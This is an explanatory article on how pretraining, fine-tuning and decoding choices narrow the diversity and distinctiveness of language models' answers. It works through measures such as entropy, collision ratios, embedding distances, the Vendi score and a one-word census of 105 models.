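# How Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Affect the Diversity and Distinctiveness of Language Models' Judgement

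## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Either phase could make a model's opinions more ordinary. Web text repeats popular views far more often than rare ones, and people who compare two answers may prefer the one that sounds familiar. Researchers call this possible result mode collapse, diversity collapse or homogenisation, among other names.

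This matters more because people don't use language models only to tidy their prose. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, most ChatGPT conversations concern everyday tasks such as seeking information and practical guidance. Managers ask for advice too. Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* describes thousands of simulations in which leading models recommended business strategies. The models picked the same fashionable strategies almost every time, whatever the context. A fashionable strategy can be the right one, but clients gain nothing from describing their company if the model would have recommended the same strategy without the description.

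### From web text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues documents well but, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions.

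All training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on chosen example answers instead of web text, so that it learns to imitate them. Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, also describes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

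Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human taste with a program that checks whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code works. Türkoğlu gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 problems of a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through this kind of training, with no SFT beforehand. Another difference, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as basic, is that SFT teaches a model from answers somebody else supplied, while reinforcement learning updates it from its own answers.

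Post-training is much smaller in scale than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, SFT and RLHF together took about 65 units of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3 model. About 40 labellers, most of them English-speaking, supplied the human feedback. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage of Olmo 3, a more recent family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The developers also mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining, so even a modern "base" model has been trained on more than raw web text. This complicates any comparison that treats the base model as a clean record of what people wrote.

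### How a model draws an answer

Suppose that 50% of informed writers hold position A on some question, 30% hold B and 20% hold C. Suppose also that a model has learned these shares exactly, and that a single token determines which position its answer takes. (Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, but using one keeps the arithmetic simple.) Another step is still needed to turn the model's probability distribution into an answer.

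Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Asked a hundred times, the model answers A a hundred times, although it has learned about B and C perfectly well. Sampling instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a hundred requests yield roughly 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs. A setting called temperature, written $T$, moves between these behaviours. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

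$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

which has the following effect on the three positions:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Very high | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows", so raising it can't restore a distinction that fine-tuning has removed. If fine-tuning has moved the model to 98% for A and 1% each for B and C, raising the temperature to 2 still leaves A at 83%. B and C remain equal because the model's probabilities no longer reflect B's greater support. High temperatures also make implausible tokens more likely. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that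 if each token has a 3% chance of being implausible, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one such token, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

For that reason, many systems exclude improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 75% keeps A and B and drops C, so the decoding rule removes a view that one in five informed writers holds, without any further training.

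Users cannot always change these settings. Anthropic returns an error when a user sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and its *Release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can also fail.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Output diversity is how much one model's answers differ when people ask it the same thing repeatedly. Distinctiveness is how much a model's usual answers differ from those of other models or of people. Convergence means that different models give the same answers to the same question. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Complaints that language models "all sound the same" can refer to low diversity, low distinctiveness or convergence, and people sometimes take one of these as proof of another.

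A model that answers C every time is distinctive, since most writers disagree with it, but it has no diversity. A model that samples A, B and C at 50%, 30% and 20% is quite diverse but not distinctive, because its most frequent answer is unsurprising.

The diversity of each model's answers also doesn't show whether different models agree. If 50% of people answer A, 30% answer B and 20% answer C, ten models could match that split with five that always answer A, three that always answer B and two that always answer C. No model would ever vary its answer, but the models would not have converged, and a person who consulted all ten would meet every opinion in proportion. If all ten always answered C, they would have converged completely but would still be distinctive compared with people. Distinctiveness therefore means little without a stated comparison group.

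Measuring calibration requires questions whose answers someone can eventually check. Suppose later evidence settles many questions of this kind, and the majority position, A, proves right 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A model that always answers A with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no diversity. Two models that always answer C are equally distinctive, but the one that gives C a 20% chance is calibrated, while the one that gives it 90% is badly overconfident. If ten models converge on A with 95% confidence, a user may take their agreement as confirmation, even though A is right only half the time. Agreement is not itself a fault, though, since ten well-calibrated models should agree about 7 × 8.

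That last point is why mode collapse has to be defined relative to a reference distribution. A model has collapsed when its answers concentrate on one or a few options beyond what the reference distribution warrants. For arithmetic, the reference warrants only one answer. For the question with three positions, a model that always answers A has collapsed relative to informed writers. An answer that lays out all three positions is an awkward case, because the model could repeat it word for word every time and still leave the user well informed.

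Collapse is also hard to notice. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, the essayist Gwern argues that it persists because post-training often makes the default answer much better, while the loss of diversity is visible only across many outputs. A user who asks once and gets answer A can't tell whether the model would always give A or would sometimes give B or C.

### How the subject began

The phrase "mode collapse" entered discussion of language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The term had earlier described a fault in image-generating networks. The post described the behavior of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned relative of GPT-3. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on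 each successive token. The older base model, davinci, gave varied replies.

The contrast was starker with random numbers. When janus asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Telling text-davinci-002 that a fair die had produced the number did not remove the bias, but having it imitate a Python interpreter did. This suggests that at least some of the variety had survived and needed the right prompt to bring it out.

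Raising the temperature helped less. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became mostly incoherent, though the parts that still made sense followed the same template. janus also rewrote parts of an answer midway and let the model continue, and it usually returned to almost the same closing sentence. The post adds a second-hand story from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that its developers had accidentally overtrained for positive sentiment, which ended every story at a wedding party.

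The post's original title attributed the observed behaviour to RLHF. In November 2022, janus reported that text-davinci-002 had apparently not been trained with RLHF, retitled the post and apologised for spreading the assumption. OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given top marks. The observations still held, but direct RLHF training could no longer explain them. RLHF may still have had an indirect effect, since some of those highly rated outputs could have come from models trained with it.

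In March 2023 another post on the same forum argued that RLHF was not especially to blame. The fixation on 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently the most varied. The post suggested that RLHF might even protect variety because it usually includes a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. A commenter replied that the post had measured the wrong thing. Stories that all end in a wedding can still differ a good deal in wording, so a measure of uncertainty about the next token could miss their sameness.

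Neither side could settle the matter with those models, because outsiders did not know what data had gone into them. The exchange is out of date as evidence about current systems, and it was always weak evidence because it relied on only a few prompts. But it left two good questions: which stage of training reduces diversity, and whether to measure diversity in words or in meanings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could address both with Olmo 3, because its developers had published the model and the data at every stage.

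### The argument under test

The case that all this makes language models worse advisers has six premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model common views.
2. Fine-tuning moves it further towards typical answers.
3. The narrowing reaches the model's judgement, not only its wording.
4. Other models narrow in the same way.
5. Such advice is worth less, to one user or to many.
6. The lost range is hard to recover.

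Therefore homogenisation limits language models as advisers.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. It could hold without premise 1, because if pretraining left a model with a faithful 50%, 30% and 20% split and fine-tuning then pushed it to A, the user would be no better off. It does need premise 3, because a model that phrases everything alike but still weighs A, B and C on their merits is dull to read but good to consult. Premise 4 determines whether a second opinion from another company's model is worth having.

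Premise 1 is also easy to misread. A model that predicted perfectly would give C its full 20%. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that next-token prediction inherently favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers, which is true of greedy decoding but not of prediction itself. Its other point, that training text overrepresents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, seems stronger in our example, because the 20% of informed writers who hold C may account for far less than 20% of the web. The review also supports premise 5, arguing that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. But a lone user who wants one best guess may lose nothing by hearing A.

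Researchers disagree about premise 4. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often produce strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that much of the similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt, though some remains after they account for this.

On premise 6, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse in diversity on their own, while Schaeffer and colleagues find that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Karouzos and colleagues tested switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which did not restore variety, but did not test rewording the prompt to ask for it.

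## How the variety of a model's answers is measured

Whether prompting restores variety depends on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of the answers' spread nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when they had a language model sort the answers by main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The second measure matters more to someone who wants advice.

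### Counting answers

Measurement is easiest when every answer falls into one of a few labelled options. Take a model that matches the informed writers' 50%, 30% and 20% split between A, B and C. The collision probability is the chance that two separate answers match. Both are A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, both are B with probability 0.09, and both are C with probability 0.04, so

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

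Dividing 1 by this gives the effective number of answers, 2.63. The model repeats itself as often as a hypothetical model that chose evenly among 2.63 options.

Shannon entropy gives a second effective number. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over the answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 1.03, \qquad e^{H} = 2.80$$

This figure is higher because squaring shrinks small probabilities, so C counts for less in the collision probability. Ecologists use a family of such numbers to count species, with a setting called the order that determines how much rare species matter. At order 0, every position that appears counts fully, which gives 3. Entropy is order 1 and collision probability is order 2. At infinite order, only the most common position matters, which gives 2.

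The effective number of answers can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from collision probability or entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and thirty others 1% of the time each. Collision probability gives an effective number of 2.03, almost the same as for a model that splits evenly between two answers, while entropy gives 5.11. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the most common answer. In their experiment with metaphors about time, 80.5% of 750 answers mentioned a river, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

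### Comparing the model with a reference

An effective number, like mode collapse, has to be judged against a reference. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make the comparison with the collision ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{collision probability of the model}}{\text{collision probability of the reference}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model repeats itself as often as two members of the reference population agree. Above 1, the model has collapsed. Below 1, it is over-dispersed, meaning that its answers vary too much. With informed writers as the reference, the ratio for several possible models is as follows:

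| Model's split between A, B and C | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (collision) | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.80 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.12 | 1.04 | 2.53 |
| 33.3% each | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 2.80 | 2.63 | 1.00 |

A model that divides its answers equally among positions gives C as much weight as A, even though far fewer informed writers hold C. On a question that the evidence has nearly settled, dividing answers equally would produce false balance. A model can also spread its answers by inventing positions that no informed person holds.

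Over-dispersion happens in practice. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. When the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. On programming problems, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it. One of the Qwen models was too uniform on surveys and too varied on code, so it makes little sense to call a model collapsed without naming the task.

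Whole programs almost never match exactly, so for code the researchers replaced "match or no match" with a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. This also works for any other kind of text that has a suitable similarity score.

A model can have the right amount of variety, and so a ratio of 1, even when its distribution is far from the reference. The last model in the table answers C half the time and A only a fifth of the time, yet its ratio is 1.00. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model close to the reference must therefore have roughly the right amount of variety.

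### From words to meanings

Two paragraphs of advice rarely match word for word, so researchers need another way to measure how similar they are. A common method divides the number of distinct n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words, by the total number of n-grams. "The plan will fail" and "the plan will succeed" contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, for a score of 0.67. "The plan will fail" and "this scheme cannot work" express the same judgement but score the maximum of 1, because no two-word sequence repeats.

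The score also falls as answers get longer, because words recur. Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of distinct sequences, $U$, by the number that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$ would be expected to produce:

$$\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

They average the result over sequences of one to five tokens. The correction does nothing about paraphrases.

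Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity scores can distinguish varied content from varied wording. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of answers to the same question, some with varied content and some with a single message in varied words. When the question was what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes, one set ranged from "pretty much everything" to "why do you even care?", while the other contained five ways of saying "not much". Human raters easily separated the two kinds of set, but the distinct n-gram score could not. The score did closely follow changes in temperature, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly alters a text's form rather than its content. They studied models of the GPT-2 era, but their conclusion fits what janus later saw in text-davinci-002.

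Embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two answers is 1 when their embedding vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

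Diversity scores based on word counts and on embeddings can change in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared a fully trained Olmo 3 reasoning model with its base model on creative writing. The length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The n-gram score alone would have suggested that post-training made the stories more diverse.

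Even quite different answers to the same prompt have an embedding similarity of about 0.7, which is one reason Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the use of fixed thresholds. Embedding measures can also confuse differences in style with differences in content. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), an embedding measure identified ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but its answers were unusual mainly in length and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave more conventional answers than most models.

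Averages also flatten out. With two unrelated and equally common answers the mean distance is 0.5, with four it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling of variety adds less to the score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this by combining similarity with an effective number. They put the similarity of every pair of $n$ answers into a table, divide it by $n$, and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are shares that add up to 1, one for each independent direction in which the answers vary. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

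$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose ten answers consist of five As, three Bs and two Cs, with a similarity of 1 within each position and 0 between positions. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is 2.80, the same as for entropy. If the embedding model instead gives different positions a similarity of 0.7, the largest share rises to 0.82 and the score falls to 1.82, although the answers have not changed. A Vendi score of 1.8 therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has fewer than two opinions, and scores from different embedding models are not comparable. Effective rank, the statistic that nearly tripled in the poet experiment, is calculated in a closely related way and can also rise when only vocabulary and sentence structure change.

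The Vendi score needs no reference distribution. Friedman and Dieng count this as an advantage because researchers can use the score where no reference exists, and they recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. Because it makes no comparison with a reference, the score cannot by itself detect mode collapse as defined here. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, and recommends a low order for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates.

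Despite these faults, measures of content were consistently more accurate than measures of wording when *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compared them on three sets of sentence-writing tasks. The content measures included Vendi scores computed from embeddings.

Embeddings may still place "the plan will fail" close to "the plan will succeed", because both concern the prospects of a plan. An inference classifier is better suited to such pairs because it is trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. They then subtract the mean over all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score of 1 means they are logically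 unrelated, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh implications.

This method has two weaknesses. The classifier works on single sentences, so the researchers pair the sentences of two answers by position, which can give misleading results when the answers make the same points in a different order. The method also can't be used to distinguish several real points of view from mere inconsistency, so Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which of the two explained why the Olmo 3 reasoning model stayed above 1 on contested questions.

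### When answers ought to differ

None of these scores measures whether variety was desirable. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on functional diversity, which means that a user would see two answers as meaningfully different for the task. The paper distinguishes eight kinds of task. If a question has one right answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is largest, the answers should not differ. Answers to a mathematics problem should use different methods to reach the same result, and stories should have different plots or settings. Answers to a request for advice should offer different views, so ten rewordings of the same view would count as one answer.

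If a diversity measure ignores the task, errors can look like progress. Jain and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, higher temperatures and generic requests for diversity produced about two different answers in every five attempts. At most one could be right, but a general diversity score would have gone up.

To check their categories against human perception, they asked 11 people whether the answers in each of 105 pairs from GPT-4o differed meaningfully. Another 11 people judged the same pairs after being given the definition for the relevant kind of task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models given the same definitions reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the first group, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. The judging models agreed perfectly with the human majority on advice, but the study is small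 and included only 15 pairs of that kind.

A model that always laid out A, B and C in full would still get the lowest possible score, because functional diversity, like the other measures, compares a model's answers only with one another.

### The One-Word Census

Another way to avoid arguments about meaning is to ask for answers too short to need interpretation. The October 2026 version of Parikh's census put 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty labs. Ninety-five of the prompts name a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and the other asks for any word. Each model was to answer each prompt eight times, each time in a fresh conversation with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. A script reduced each reply to a single lower-case word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches, without using embeddings or a judging model. Some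 models were withdrawn before Parikh expanded the set of prompts, so the census has 78,348 valid answers out of a planned 80,640.

Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, in bits:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of different answers that all the models gave, including the model under test. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's overall score is the average of the scores for all its answers.

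Suppose the other models have named a tree 100 times, with 50 oaks, 30 maples and 20 pines. (The real answers were far more lopsided.) An oak then scores $-\log_2(51/103)$, or 1.01 bits, a maple 1.73 and a pine 2.29. A baobab, which no other model named, raises $V$ to 4 and scores 6.70. A model that always answers "pine" averages 2.29 bits, while one that names the three trees in the same proportions as the others averages 1.49. The first model scores higher despite having no output diversity, because surprisal measures distinctiveness.

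Diversity and distinctiveness are hard to measure separately in practice. Across the 105 models, surprisal correlated at 0.85 with the number of different answers a model gave per sample, since a model that samples widely produces rare words more often. Parikh therefore also computes a score from each model's most frequent answer alone, which better distinguishes a model with a stable preference for unusual answers from one that gives them because it samples widely.

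The census cannot show how a model reasons, qualifies a claim or responds to a follow-up question. Its one-word rule would force a model to pick A, B or C even if it would normally explain all three. When Parikh removed the rule, most of the favourite answers stayed the same (oak got 94% with the rule and 95% without it), though the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The models ranked rather differently in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.58. The wording of the question also affected the answers. Diamond made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone". The census can test whether models give typical answers (premise 2) and whether they give the same ones (premise 4), but it provides little evidence on whether the narrowing extends to their judgement (premise 3), because naming a tree involves no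 weighing of evidence.

### Choices that change the result

Whether a model counts as collapsed can depend on the population it is compared with. Suppose that web text splits 65%, 30% and 5% between A, B and C. A model that reproduces the web exactly has a collision ratio of 1.00 against the web and 1.36 against informed writers, so it is faithful by the first comparison and collapsed by the second. Parikh's human comparison uses word lists from American undergraduates around 2004, and students elsewhere would have set a different standard. When asked for a country, 66% of the American students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

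The number of samples matters because rare views are easy to miss. A model that gives C 20% of the time has a 17% chance of never giving it in eight attempts, and a 3% chance in sixteen, the number that Karouzos and colleagues use. Small samples also make answers look more uniform than they are. Squaring the observed shares in effect lets every answer match itself, so eight answers from a faithful model give an average collision probability of 0.46, when the true figure is 0.38. For their survey respondents, Skobelev and colleagues avoid this by counting matches only between different people. If $m_a$ of $m$ respondents choose answer $a$, their estimate is

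$$\frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Lowering the sampling temperature can produce apparent collapse without any training. Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At 0.6, a model that has learned the 50%, 30% and 20% split perfectly answers A 61% of the time, B 26% and C 13%, for a collision ratio of 1.20. Using one setting for all models keeps the comparison controlled, but the absolute figures understate the variety the base model has learned.

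Researchers may have no control over a commercial model's temperature. When Parikh repeated the census at a requested temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers that varied about as much as before. These models included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Researchers can measure such models only as their providers serve them, and cannot separate the effects of training from those of the provider's settings.

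Finally, researchers must decide whether to count bad answers, since a model can score as diverse by making many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure the embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the diversity that post-training removed was also missing among the correct answers, so removing errors doesn't explain most of the loss. On one set of programming problems the figure was under 10%, so post-training had mostly removed errors. This filter requires a way to check correctness, which the question with three positions lacks. A grader who throws out answers that seem weak may throw out C simply because it is unfamiliar.

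## Whether pretraining makes a model's views average

Premise 1 says that pretraining gives a model common views. Whether it does so depends on what the training rewards. At each token of the training text, the model incurs a loss of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it had given to the token that came next. Suppose the question with three positions comes up many times in that text, and the writers answer A, B and C in shares $p_i$ of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average loss on those answers is

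$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the writers' answers, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares. A model that has learned the 50%, 30% and 20% split therefore has the lowest possible loss, 1.03. Dividing the probability evenly gives a loss of 1.10. Next-token training penalises mode collapse severely. Putting 98% on A and 1% on each of the others raises the loss to 2.31, and giving B zero probability makes the loss infinite the first time a writer chooses B.

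Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the same result for a crowd of authors. If $k$ writers contribute equally, the model with the lowest loss is the mixture of their individual distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is what follows. A mixture keeps each writer's answers at their own frequency rather than blending them into a compromise. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, so real models will only approximate the mixture, least accurately for views that are rare in their training data.

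### Three meanings of "average"

A numerical question shows the difference better than positions A, B and C, which have no midpoint. Suppose 50% of informed writers forecast growth of 2%, 30% forecast 5% and 20% forecast 10%. The mean is 4.5%, which none of them forecast. The most common forecast is 2%. A forecast drawn at random is 2%, 5% or 10%, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

A program trained to minimise squared error would learn to answer with the average forecast, 4.5%. An ideal base model would give that figure only if somebody had written it. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it draws forecasts at random, in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. Greedy decoding always gives the most common forecast, so even a model that matched the data perfectly would over-represent common text, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out.

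In longer answers, greedy decoding can even miss the most common view. Suppose 50% of writers support A, half of them beginning with "Yes" and half with "Certainly", while 30% support B and all begin with "No". "No" is then the most likely first word, at 30% against 25% each for "Yes" and "Certainly", so greedy decoding picks it and the answer goes on to defend B. Because the model continues the text it has already produced, an answer that begins by defending B will probably keep defending B. Next-token prediction should produce bland compromise only where the writers themselves were bland.

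### How a prompt changes the mixture

A lawyer is likelier than a chemist to write about contracts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, allow for this by giving each writer a weight that depends on the context:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

The weight $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that writer $i$ would be the one writing, given the text so far, so naming an author or a setting in a prompt can change a model's opinion. Suppose a quarter of the text on the question comes from specialists, who split 20%, 30% and 50% between A, B and C, and the rest comes from generalists, who split 60%, 30% and 10%. Together they produce the earlier split of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the prompt reads like the opening of an article in a specialist journal, the specialists' weight might rise to 90%. The model should then answer A 24% of the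 time, B 30% and C 46%, and greedy decoding will give C. A base model therefore has a default mixture of views for prompts that give few clues about the writer, but no single set of views that could be called average.

Changing the context does not guarantee varied answers within it. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of all answers. Sourati and colleagues cite a similar problem when prompts assign a model a social identity, because the model's answers may capture only the mean of that group's views. However, Parikh tested models that had already been fine-tuned as assistants, so the fruit result cannot show how much of the narrowness was already there after pretraining.

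### Word frequency and the favourite answer

Parikh used the census of one-word answers to test a cruder version of premise 1, that models simply repeat the words they have seen most. For each category, Parikh looked up how common each of the models' answers is in general text. The models' favourite was the most common of these words in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", but of the 828 answers to "Name a vegetable", 92% were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato". When models could pick any word, their favourite was "serendipity", with 46% of answers, although it ranked 113th in general-text frequency among the 122 words they gave. The models gave their favourite 63% of the time, compared with an average of 12% for a program that drew from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

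Frequency still had some influence, as models tended to give common words more often than rare ones within a category (an average correlation of 0.30). But the size of the favourite's lead was almost unrelated to how common the word was (a correlation of 0.08). The test also favoured the frequency explanation, because it left out common words that no model had given.

However, it rules out less than it may seem to. A good next-token predictor should estimate which word follows a request to name a vegetable, and "carrot" may be more common in people's answers to that request than in their other writing. Human answers to the same kind of request are a better comparison, but they don't match the models' answers either. When asked for a tree, 31% of the American undergraduates in the word lists Parikh used named oak first, while 95% of the models' answers were oak. When Parikh counted only each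 model's most frequent answer, the top answer among models matched the top answer among students in only 5 of 14 categories. Those students don't represent everyone who writes on the web well, but the models' top answers are clearly not just the most common words, and perhaps not the most common human answers.

Pretraining nevertheless supplies much of the preference. Parikh took about six of the most popular answers in each category and measured the probability that several open base models gave each one. The base models ranked the favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share, which stayed at 68% in the larger Olmo 3.1 model. But when Parikh sampled answers from the base version of that model, only 23% were the favourite, partly because a base model does not always answer the question.

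The two results suggest that a base model has learned which answers are typical in context, as distinct from which words are common, and that it still gives the alternatives substantial probability. Later training sharpens that preference. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weak form, because pretraining gives models a shared leaning but leaves their answers far from uniform. There are exceptions, such as the larger Olmo base model, which never produced "serendipity" in 199 answers. Because recent pretraining data can include text from earlier assistants, some of the leaning may also have come from other models' fine-tuning.

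### What thins rare views before fine-tuning

A model that accurately reproduces the mix of views in its training text also reproduces any bias in how that text was selected. Developers filter web pages for quality before pretraining, and a filter can unintentionally favour one view. Suppose 50% of pages support A, 30% support B and 20% support C, and the filter keeps 90%, 80% and 40% of them respectively, perhaps because C's supporters mostly write on informal forums. The shares in the remaining text are about 58%, 31% and 10%, and the model will learn them as accurately as it would have learned the original ones.

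Pretraining text doesn't represent people equally, since a group that publishes ten times as much per person gets ten times the weight. Sourati and colleagues argue that models therefore drift towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthier and Global North populations. A model may still know other views, because a small share of trillions of tokens can be a lot of text. It is more likely that the model seldom gives those views by default, so users who don't know to ask for them rarely see them.

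Training on text written by earlier models causes further loss. Researchers call the damage that builds up this way "model collapse", which is different from mode collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a fair die. Someone rolls the die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights it to match those rolls, so the new die can never roll a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die would miss the 2 about 16% of the time, and ten draws from our informed writers would miss C about 11% of the time.

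With billions of samples, bad luck of this kind hardly matters except for very rare views. Decoding can do more damage. Imagine a series of models, each of which learns its predecessor's output perfectly, and whose users always sample at a temperature of 0.5:

| Source of the text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed writers | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First model | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Second model | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
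| Third model | 98.3% | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |

No model in the series made a mistake in learning, but C has practically vanished.

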